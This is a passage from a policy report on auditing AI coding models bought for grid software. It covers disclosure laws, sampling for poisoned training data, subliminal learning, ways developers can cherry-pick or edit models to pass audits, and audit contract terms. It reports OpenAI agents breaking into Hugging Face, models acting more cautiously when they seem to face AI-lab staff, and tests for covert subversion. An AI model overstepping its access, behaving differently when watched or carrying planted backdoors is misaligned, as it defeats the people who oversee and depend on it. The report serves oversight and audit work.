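| 1b, supply chain information | How, when and from whom the data came; licences, vendors, contracts, workers | Which contractors handled the data? | Mostly through complaints from data owners, vendors or workers |
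| 2a, membership access | A yes or no on whether a given document is in the data | Did the model train on this tampered repository? | Only by looking at the data |
| 2b, subset access | Samples or portions of the data | What is the material typically like? | By testing whether the model finds the samples more predictable than similar new text |
| 2c, full access | Everything used in one or more stages of training | Does a known kind of bad material appear anywhere? | In the same way, though omissions are very hard to detect |

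Shen and colleagues point out that showing the developer used the disclosed data does not show that it used nothing else. Even with full access, an outsider can test for undisclosed data only by guessing what that data might be. A later section covers methods for proving which data went into a training run.

Membership access has a weakness too, because its answers depend on what counts as the same document. A simple search for matching wording misses paraphrases and translations. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which models reproduced a text even though the training data contained none of its word sequences. If the grid operator asks about one tampered file and the answer is "no", the training data could therefore still contain an altered copy.

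Shen and colleagues mainly argue that disclosure policies fail in three ways. One is what they call the specification gap, where a law demands information that cannot serve its stated purpose. For example, someone who wants to know whether a model learned from their personal data needs membership access, but the reviewed rules require only descriptions.

The enforcement gap is that no one is in place to check that disclosures exist and are true. Food labels in the United States offer a comparison. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet it later stopped random checks. Food regulators at least employ many scientists, whereas few agencies have AI experts.

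The impact gap occurs when accurate information changes nobody's behaviour, because readers do not understand it or have no better product to choose. Companies can also respond to disclosure rules in unhelpful ways. After US law required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, since over-reporting carried little risk. An AI developer can similarly write that its training data "may include" almost anything.

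A grid operator is better placed than a shopper because it can hire someone to read a supplier's answers about training and can refuse to sign the contract. But if every capable coding model learned from roughly the same web pages, switching suppliers may not get the operator a model trained on better data.

### What the law makes developers disclose

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a developer must post the summary on its website and wherever it publicly distributes the model, by the time the model goes on the EU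 market. The form requires less detail about licensed data. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed a stricter template, acknowledges in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the form covers every stage from pretraining to post-training. But it objects that the Commission accepts broad ranges for the size and composition of datasets, when Open Future had asked for exact figures.

The same Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to keep unpublished technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and to give some of it to companies that build on the model. The supplier of grid software may be such a company, so the operator should ask to see what the supplier received. The Act exempts many freely licensed open-weight models from these two duties, though not from the public summary.

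Makers of high-risk systems must document how they collected and prepared their data, and must give users relevant information about the datasets. An internal admin console would probably not count as high-risk, but AI that acts as a safety component in running the grid probably would. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure and employment, and 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. A system already in service by then generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly. An operator that buys in 2026 may therefore never receive this documentation unless its contract requires it. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

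California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must include the data sources, the approximate number of data points, any personal or copyrighted material, licensing, processing and the use of model-generated data. The law exempts some high-stakes systems, including those that operate aircraft in US airspace.

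| Disclosure | Who sees it | Legal position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Anyone | The AI Office can enforce it for newer models; older ones have until August 2027 |
| EU model documentation | The AI Office on request; in part, companies that build on the model | In force, with an exemption for many open-weight models |
| EU high-risk documentation | Authorities; in part, the system's users | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
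| California AB 2013 summary | Anyone | In force, with no agency assigned to enforce it |

EU fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But in California the attorney general would probably have to sue under a general unfair competition law, and Shen and colleagues note that the maximum penalty under that law is $2,500 per violation. None of these laws gives a buyer membership access or a sample of the data.

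### What developers have filed

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin tracks the EU summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*. By early December 2026 it had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that, on its preliminary analysis, needed one but had none. OpenAI had filed a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither list included a model from Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai, whose coding models an operator might well consider.

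AIAL grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using the method described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Of the 64 summaries it had graded, 27 scored D+ or lower for usefulness, including every one from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The best grades went mostly to smaller developers that favour openness, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. The grades largely reflect how well a summary serves copyright holders, so a high grade does not mean the data are free of tampering.

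The missing details also matter for security. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template has a field for them. Most developers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not give the version. New versions come out periodically, so a reader cannot tell whether the training data included a page that someone altered last spring.

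Enforcement seems to have produced more summaries. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had published no summary, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. AIAL's count of published summaries roughly doubled between August and December, and DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent joined MiniMax among the Chinese companies on the list. The number of missing summaries also rose, partly because developers kept releasing models.

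Filings in California are even less detailed. Shen and colleagues describe a short statement from OpenAI and one from Google that covers all its generative AI products together. Anthropic gave the most detail, including some on how it acquires and processes data. Shen and colleagues judge none of the three statements specific enough to protect anyone's personal data or copyright. xAI, the maker of Grok, sued to block the law instead.

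### What vendors tell public buyers

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when American local governments ask AI vendors directly about their systems. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, has vendors complete an AI FactSheet of 23 open-ended questions. The researchers collected 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

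Two researchers independently scored each FactSheet on a three-point scale, from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure), and then settled their differences. Sixteen of the 39 vendors scored 3 on intended use. Only seven did on training data, where ten scored 2 and 22 scored 1. One vendor wrote that its dataset was "collected with proprietary methods", and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed. Twenty-one vendors reported no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy without giving a number.

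The interviews help explain this. The coalition publishes many of the FactSheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertising. Vendors also expect competitors to use public records requests to obtain anything they write to a government. Many lack the information because they build on models such as GPT-4, whose developers have not told them what the training data contained. The grid operator's supplier could easily be in the same position.

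The sample is small and covers only vendors in one coalition, where the researchers also volunteered. The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, so even a statement that scored 3 may be false. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation and relying on audits, pilots or tests for the technical assessment. One agency employee told them that a vendor answered more openly once it trusted that the questions were not a trap.

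### Checking the answers

Some checks take little effort. The operator can compare a developer's EU summary with its California statement and with the supplier's answers. If the developer says that it collected nothing after June, the operator can test this by asking the model about events in September with web search switched off. The operator can also compare filings with court cases, as AIAL did. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summaries list no scraped websites. A contradiction shows that some statement is wrong or incomplete, but agreement is much weaker evidence because a careful company can make all its documents match.

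A buyer with subset access can read the data themselves, or at least a sample. If the data contain N documents, of which k are bad, the chance that a random sample of n documents includes at least one bad one is approximately

P ≈ 1 − e^(−nk/N)

Sampling works well for common problems. If one document in a hundred contains personal records, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

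Poisoned data can be far rarer. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) cites 2025 research by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that found about 250 documents can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model with 13 billion weights.

Suppose the coding model's training data contain a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and auditors read a million at random. Then nk/N is 0.25, and the chance that their sample includes a poisoned document is about 22%. To raise that chance to 95%, they would have to read about 12 million documents. At a minute each, that would take one person 200,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work.

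This assumes that the auditors recognise every poisoned document on sight. If they recognise only one in ten, they need to check about 120 million documents for the same 95%. The sample must also be random, and the auditors should draw it themselves, because a developer that chooses which documents to show can leave out the bad ones.

Good records of where each document came from can make the search much easier. Suppose the developer can show that 990 million of the documents came from sources it controls or has vetted, which leaves 10 million from open code-sharing sites. If all 250 poisoned documents are among those 10 million, a random sample of 120,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. One person could read that many in about a year. This works only if the poisoned documents are in the group the auditors search, and mislabeled sources would lead them to search the wrong group.

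With full access, software can search all billion documents, but like a deployment filter it finds only known signs of trouble.

### Traits that reading cannot reveal

Training data can also pass on a trait that an auditor would not see by reading it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After discarding any output that was not a plain list, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. In a similar experiment, the first model had learned to give harmful answers, and its number lists passed on some of that tendency even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

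This happens because both models start from the same weights. Giving the first model a trait shifts its weights, which slightly changes everything it writes, including numbers. Training the second model to imitate that output tends to push its weights in the same direction, and so towards the same trait. In the experiments, the effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different families.

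Developers often use one of their own models to write training data for the next, so the condition for subliminal learning can easily arise. Reading the generated text is not an adequate check in that case. The operator has to ask which model wrote the text, what is known about its behaviour, and whether it shares an ancestor with the model trained on the text.

Some developers may not want to answer questions about how they trained their models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on a huge scale. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The agencies accept it as a legitimate technique, but say that the six companies violated the American companies'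 terms of use and collected billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, often through resellers that hid who was asking. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used large amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

These are accusations by a government that competes with China over AI, and at least one detail looks wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

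If the distillation accusations are broadly right, a model's declared lineage can be accurate and still leave out much of what shaped it. Kimi K3 could have started from Moonshot's own weights and still learned many of its habits from Claude. A distilled model can pick up errors and habits visible in the answers it was trained on. On the evidence so far, subliminal learning is not the main worry in such cases, because the two models come from different families.

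The agencies also recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the copied data less useful. A buyer of a rival's model trained on those answers would not know which skills had suffered. The recommended warning signs include new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage. An independent tester's account can look much the same, so testers should tell the developer in advance or risk evaluating altered answers.

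### When the developer chooses which model to show

A developer can describe a model fully and truthfully and still mislead a buyer, if it trained many models and presents the one that suits it. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, November 2026) measures how much freedom this gives developers. The paper studies small prediction models of the kind that banks and courts use, not language models.

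For any such task, many models are about equally accurate but disagree about individual cases. If L* is the error of a reference model that an honest analyst would choose, the near-equal models are those with

L(f) ≤ (1 + ε)L*

With ε at 1%, a model qualifies if its error is at most 1% worse than the reference model's. The researchers trained thousands of models on each of four public datasets. In the test data, at least one qualifying model reversed the reference model's decision for 4.6% of people in an income dataset, 12.8% of applicants for home-equity credit, 38.4% of criminal defendants and 48.5% of applicants in a small German credit dataset. When the models also had to pass checks on fairness and other aspects of performance, the figures fell to between 3.4% and 35%. No single model reversed all those decisions. The figures show how often a developer that wanted a different decision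 in one particular case could have found a qualifying model that gave it.

Editing the weights directly is more powerful. Suppose a model's score for person i is based on θ·φᵢ, where φᵢ is the model's internal description of that person and θ is a set of adjustable weights. A dishonest developer looks for a change δ to the weights such that

δ·φⱼ = 0 for everyone else in the test, and δ·φᵢ = c for the target

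The change moves the target's score by c and leaves every other test result unchanged. Such a change always exists if the descriptions are linearly independent, which requires at least as many adjustable weights as distinct test cases. Chou and colleagues could reverse the decision for all but one of the people they checked.

They then worked out what kind of audit would expose each practice. Documentation and black-box tests expose neither. An auditor with the training data and code can detect edited weights, because the code produces the unedited model. The same audit would not reveal cherry-picking, because the data and code do produce the chosen model. To detect cherry-picking, the auditor needs a plan, registered in advance, that states which models the developer will train and how it will choose among them. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along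 with 11 court rulings, and found none that required such a plan.

Their percentages do not carry over to language models, but developers of language models also train several versions and choose among them. This can make the zero-failure bound from the previous section misleading. A coding model that writes an exploitable flaw once in a thousand tries has about a 6% chance of getting through 2,800 trials without a failure. If a developer has 20 such models and can run the test on all of them, the chance that at least one passes is about 71% (1 − 0.94^20). The buyer, shown only the passing result, calculates an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate without knowing about the other 19 models.

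The operator should therefore ask how many candidate models the developer trained, how each one scored, who chose the final model, and what rule they used. It also helps if the operator keeps its own test tasks private, because then nobody can select a model for passing them.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have serious reasons for saying little. Their choice of data often sets their models apart, and xAI argues in its lawsuit that California's law forces it to show competitors how it trains its models. Similar objections led California's legislators to weaken the bill's requirement from "a description" to "a high-level summary". One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that it would not put its methods on a FactSheet because "that's our edge".

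This is a stronger argument against publication than against confidential disclosure. An auditor bound by a contract can read the records on the developer's premises and report only what the buyer needs to know. Public bodies can use the same arrangement to keep trade secrets out of files that competitors might request. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* argues that well-funded laboratories can certainly manage a public summary. Small developers' good grades support the claim that the workload is manageable. But many of those developers have chosen openness as a selling point, so their example is weak evidence of how much disclosure would harm a company that relies on secret data.

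Privacy is a harder objection to answer, because training data contain personal information and a buyer who receives a copy can leak it. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on redacted samples inside the developer's systems. Membership queries, which ask whether a particular record is in the training data, expose less, but even a yes or no can be sensitive if the record is a named patient's file. The developer should control who can make these queries and log them.

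Copyright is probably the hardest obstacle to disclosure. A developer that lists its sources may give evidence to people who want to sue it. Shen and colleagues conclude that a company may rationally prefer a small penalty for poor disclosure to a large copyright claim. Secrecy offers only partial protection, though. Shen and colleagues note that a US court has allowed data owners to inspect developers' training data. A Munich court ruled against OpenAI in November 2025 because its model reproduced memorised song lyrics, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

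The grid operator mainly wants to know where the code in the training data came from, which models generated some of the data, and whether anyone found tampering. It does not need a list of every book, and an auditor can report on those points without naming copyrighted works. A developer's lawyers may still object, because a court could order the developer to hand over records it prepared for the audit.

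## Securing the right to audit

A developer that answers a buyer's questions voluntarily can stop at any time. An audit right lets an auditor check the answers by examining the developer's model and records and interviewing its staff. The grid operator will usually have to negotiate this right, because the laws in force at the end of 2026 give inspection powers to regulators, not customers.

The operator's contract is with the supplier of its grid software, but the developer holds most of the records an auditor would need. Since the supplier cannot grant a right to audit the developer that it doesn't have, the operator should require the supplier to obtain that right, on terms that let the operator's auditor use it. Lawyers call this a flow-down clause. A large developer may refuse such terms to a small supplier, so the operator needs to find out before it signs, while it can still buy something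 else.

### Writing the clauses

The operator should choose the auditor. The contract can give the developer a short period, such as two weeks, to object on listed grounds, for example that the auditor also works for a competitor. If the contract doesn't settle this, the developer can reject every name the operator proposes, or offer a report from a firm it picked itself. Letting several customers share one audit also helps.

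The next clause covers what the auditor may see and do. It should list activities instead of relying on labels such as "white-box". For the coding model, the auditor should be able to:

- test the exact version in service, with and without its safety filters;
- run some of those tests through ordinary customer accounts that do not identify the tester;
- examine and fine-tune a copy of the model on the developer's servers;
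- read training records, incident logs and internal test results, including unfavourable ones;
- interview staff of its own choosing without a manager in the room.

Ordinary accounts help auditors because models can react to who seems to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes work by the nonprofit lab Transluce, which kept the task the same and varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab.

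An auditor whose contract promises only "reasonable cooperation" will probably receive a large pile of documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He said auditors need access to people most.

The developer should also have to preserve its records and have a senior officer confirm in writing that it has handed over everything the auditor asked for. When METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the researchers noticed gaps in the transcripts, and Reuters reports that a more complete set arrived only on the last of three visits. The work was planned for two days on site but took six. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that even then the researchers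 had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. The contract should therefore also set a minimum working time for the audit.

Without a fixed notice period, the developer can keep postponing the audit until the software is in service and hard to replace. A very long period gives a dishonest developer time to hide problems. Thirty days' notice for a routine audit and two days' notice after a serious incident would be a reasonable starting point, with a ban on deleting relevant records from the moment the notice arrives.

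Audit findings hold only for the configuration examined, so the operator needs a right to repeat the audit. The contract should require the supplier to report every change to that configuration, and should let the auditor decide which earlier findings still hold. Otherwise the supplier can keep citing an outdated report. A full audit after every small update would be unaffordable, so someone other than the supplier has to judge which updates are small enough not to need one.

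Developers care most about the clause on secure handling. It sets out where the auditor works, what may leave the building, when logins expire and who pays if something leaks. Operators have reason to help draft this clause rather than leave it to the developer's lawyers, because without agreed security terms the developer can refuse almost any request as too risky, and may well be right.

The auditor also has to be free to report what it finds. At a minimum, the operator and any relevant regulator should receive the full report. Before wider publication, the developer can have a fixed period to repair dangerous flaws and can ask the auditor to remove secrets of listed kinds. A finding should not be removed because it is unfavourable, and the auditor should be able to say how each removal affects its conclusions. Reuters has seen a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential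 information without the AI company's consent.

A developer's veto over publication can make an audit worthless to everyone who relies on the published result. Suppose one model in five has a serious fault, and an audit detects such a fault 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If auditors always publish, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to about 5% (0.04/0.84). If the developer can suppress bad reports and also conceal that an audit took place, a buyer who sees no report can't tell whether it was suppressed or the audit never happened. Letting the auditor announce that it completed an audit but could not publish the report would solve much of this problem, because buyers could then draw their own conclusions from the missing report.

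The auditor needs to choose which staff it interviews, and those staff need protection. Suppose 100 people worked on the coding model, and five of them know that someone tampered with the training data. If the auditor interviews 20 people at random, it has about a 68% chance of reaching at least one of the five. If the developer picks the 20, it may leave out all five. Employees who know something must also be willing to speak, so the contract should name the topics staff may discuss, make the developer tell them so in writing, and forbid it to punish anyone for an honest answer. Existing law does not reliably provide this protection. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report grave dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with power to act, but it does not list private auditors among the recipients.

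Finally, the contract needs remedies. If the penalty for refusing an audit is $100,000 and a bad result would cost the developer $10 million in lost sales, the developer will refuse. Better remedies let the operator withhold payment until the audit takes place, suspend use of the model without penalty, and end the contract with a refund if the developer does not repair a serious fault by an agreed date. An independent expert should settle disputes within weeks, because the model could be out of use before a court case ends. The threat to end the contract is credible only if the operator can run its systems without the product, so the operator should keep the old software working for a while.

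### What the law provides

| Law | Who has duties under it | What checking it provides for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of those models | The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model itself, using source code if necessary | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the makers of those systems | National authorities can inspect documentation and datasets, and source code as a last resort | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
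| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | A yearly audit by an independent third party | Enacted in 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mostly the largest | No compulsory audit; published safety frameworks and incident reports to the state | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | A state agency | No audit; working groups to set standards for auditors | Enacted in 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who offers AI audits | No audit; a state register of auditors | Enacted in 2026 |
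| New York RAISE Act | The largest frontier developers | Much as in SB 53 | Starts in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Nobody unless it passes | Nothing unless it passes | A bill |

The EU has the strongest powers. The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when documents do not show whether the developer complies, or when it is investigating a large-scale risk, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work. A developer that refuses access can face the same fines as for a missing disclosure, up to $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. But the Office decides when to use this power. A company that builds on the model, such as the grid operator's supplier, can file a complaint asking it to act.

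The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers goes further on outside evaluators. Companies that sign it commit to giving evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI. The code does not define what access is appropriate, so each developer can decide for itself.

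For most uses listed in the high-risk rules, including safety components of critical infrastructure, the maker assesses its own system before selling it. National authorities can inspect the system later and impose fines up to the same ceiling. A grid operator that wants an independent check before installing the system still has to get one by contract.

Among the American laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to submit to an outside audit. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes the law as also setting rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results, and as requiring developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An audit against such a framework shows whether the company has done what it promised, but it will not show the grid operator whether the model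 writes secure login code. Before the operator counts on these audits, its lawyers should check when the first one is due and the penalty for missing it.

California has so far dealt with developers and auditors in separate measures. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they manage risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while government bodies check their claims. SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's limits are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for the companies concerned. SB 813 and AB 1405 cover auditors. Once the state's register opens, only registered auditors may offer or carry out AI audits, so an operator with an audit in California should check that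 its auditor is registered. Virginia has also passed a law, HB 797, but it only asks a legislative commission to study how the state might license auditors.

### The White House accord and the promise of embedded evaluators

Voluntary access has developed faster than the law. The promise of embedded evaluators dates from 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving them access similar to that of a company's own risk teams and a right to publish. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, describing the access as "employee-like".

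Within a week, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, set out evaluators' own conditions in an open letter. More than 200 researchers eventually signed it, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the forum demands the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces that a company's internal assessors have. It also wants access to the board, freedom to publish, protection from retaliation and several evaluators with different specialities at each company. According to Tom's Guide, the evaluators also believe nobody should assess a company with which they have other significant business. Accenture, Anthropic's first choice, would not meet that condition.

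OpenAI then published its own principles. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises them as four areas to test and seven rules for the work. The two sides agree that assessors should control their findings and disclose conflicts of interest. OpenAI also wants scope and access settled before testing starts, and time to fix problems before publication. Settling the scope in advance means, however, that an assessor who finds something alarming outside it needs permission to look further.

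On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. NPR reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The one-page accord does not specify how such a review should work. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it.

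Meanwhile, the companies and evaluators were negotiating the details. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew would decide for themselves what to publish. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports. The companies also discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

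### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

The researchers say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken or for working with outsiders. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces posts in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, although such communication was part of his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking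 too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets. He denies leaking any.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says the breach went beyond what they described in their public letter. It denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and says it has never dismissed anyone for that.

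OpenAI has not published its evidence, and Korbak says he received nothing in writing, so an outsider can't tell which account is right. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes a post by Balesni saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their phones. If that is even partly true, the next auditor will learn less from interviews, whichever account is right. Written rules about what Korbak could tell METR would have helped both sides, because OpenAI could then name the rule he broke, if he broke one.

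### What OpenAI has put in place

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The table draws on *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, in which the blogger thezvi collected the terms from the company and the assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
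| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

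Apollo's terms with OpenAI are the most detailed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. These publication terms are close to what a buyer should want. The terms on staff are much weaker. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview and can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property.

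Many safety researchers think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's work there is narrower than METR had proposed. METR also has much less access at OpenAI than Anthropic gave it in October.

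For a buyer, the larger gap is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as an audit normally would, thezvi points out. The pilots are closer to commissioned research, though they address important questions. Apollo, for instance, will test whether training gave the models any incentive to subvert their developer, which an outside customer cannot investigate.

States can also sue AI companies, as California did with OpenAI the same week. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that no assessor has seen, but it comes after the harm.

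### Could auditors leak the model?

Developers' main objection is that every auditor gives someone another way to steal or damage a model. Hurel and colleagues take this objection seriously and divide it into seven risks, after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies. The last column of the table below applies their recommended security principles, such as minimal permissions and time limits, to an audit contract.

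| Risk | How an audit could lead to it | A term that reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or trains a copy on a mass of recorded answers | Weights stay on the developer's servers; limits on bulk queries |
| Capability reconstruction | A rival learns enough about the training method to repeat it | Notes stay on site; a waiting period before auditors join a rival |
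| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model that customers use | Auditors work only on a separate copy |
| Safety bypass | A working method for defeating safeguards gets out | Restricted circulation until the developer has fixed it |
| Accidental exposure | An auditor leaves files where others can read them | Auditors take away as little as possible |
| Credential compromise | A thief uses an auditor's login | Hardware keys and narrow permissions |
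| Access persistence | A login still works after the audit ends | Automatic expiry |

The clearest precedent is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. Most of the paper's other examples do not come from audits or evaluations, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google funded the work, which covers only closed models. Even so, they recommend matching the protection to the kind of access rather than keeping auditors out.

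They also find that shallow access is not always safe, because an attacker can distill a model using only queries. A developer that offers remote queries as the cautious option therefore still risks theft, and a few auditors in a locked room on its premises may pose less risk than a long-lived remote login.

Protecting a developer's secrets becomes a problem for the auditor when those secrets are also the evidence the auditor needs. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. One example is how a developer rewarded a model during training. The contract can send disputes over such material to a neutral expert, who reads the disputed passage and decides whether it contains a genuine secret. It should not leave that decision to the developer alone.

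### Who pays, and who is qualified?

An auditor paid by the company it audits has an incentive to be lenient. This applies to Accenture's work at Anthropic, though Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is more unusual because, according to a news report that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined.

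Defenders can answer that companies also pay their financial auditors. Transparency Coalition uses the example of Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed when the fraud came out. Fear of a similar collapse keeps auditors careful, but only if faults eventually come to light and people can trace them to the audit. That is much less certain for a backdoor than for missing money.

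Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as payment, and the possibility of losing access can influence them even if nobody threatens to withdraw it. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, but said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted. Embedded auditors also risk becoming friends with the people they assess. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's article.

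A buyer can reduce these pressures by paying the auditor directly and fixing the auditor's term in the contract, so that the developer can't end it early. If ten grid operators shared an AAL-1 audit, each would pay $30,000 to $60,000 at AVERI's estimated prices. Rotating the audit staff every year or so would limit friendships with the developer's employees, but it would also remove auditors who have become familiar with the developer's work.

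Sharing also helps with the shortage of auditors. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understands. By that standard, six people are very few for a large AI company. AI agents can do some of the reading, but Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, said their analyses often missed key details or were wrong and overconfident. Registers such as California's should eventually make it easier to find a competent auditor. In the short run they may shrink the supply, since qualified people who aren't registered have to stop auditing.

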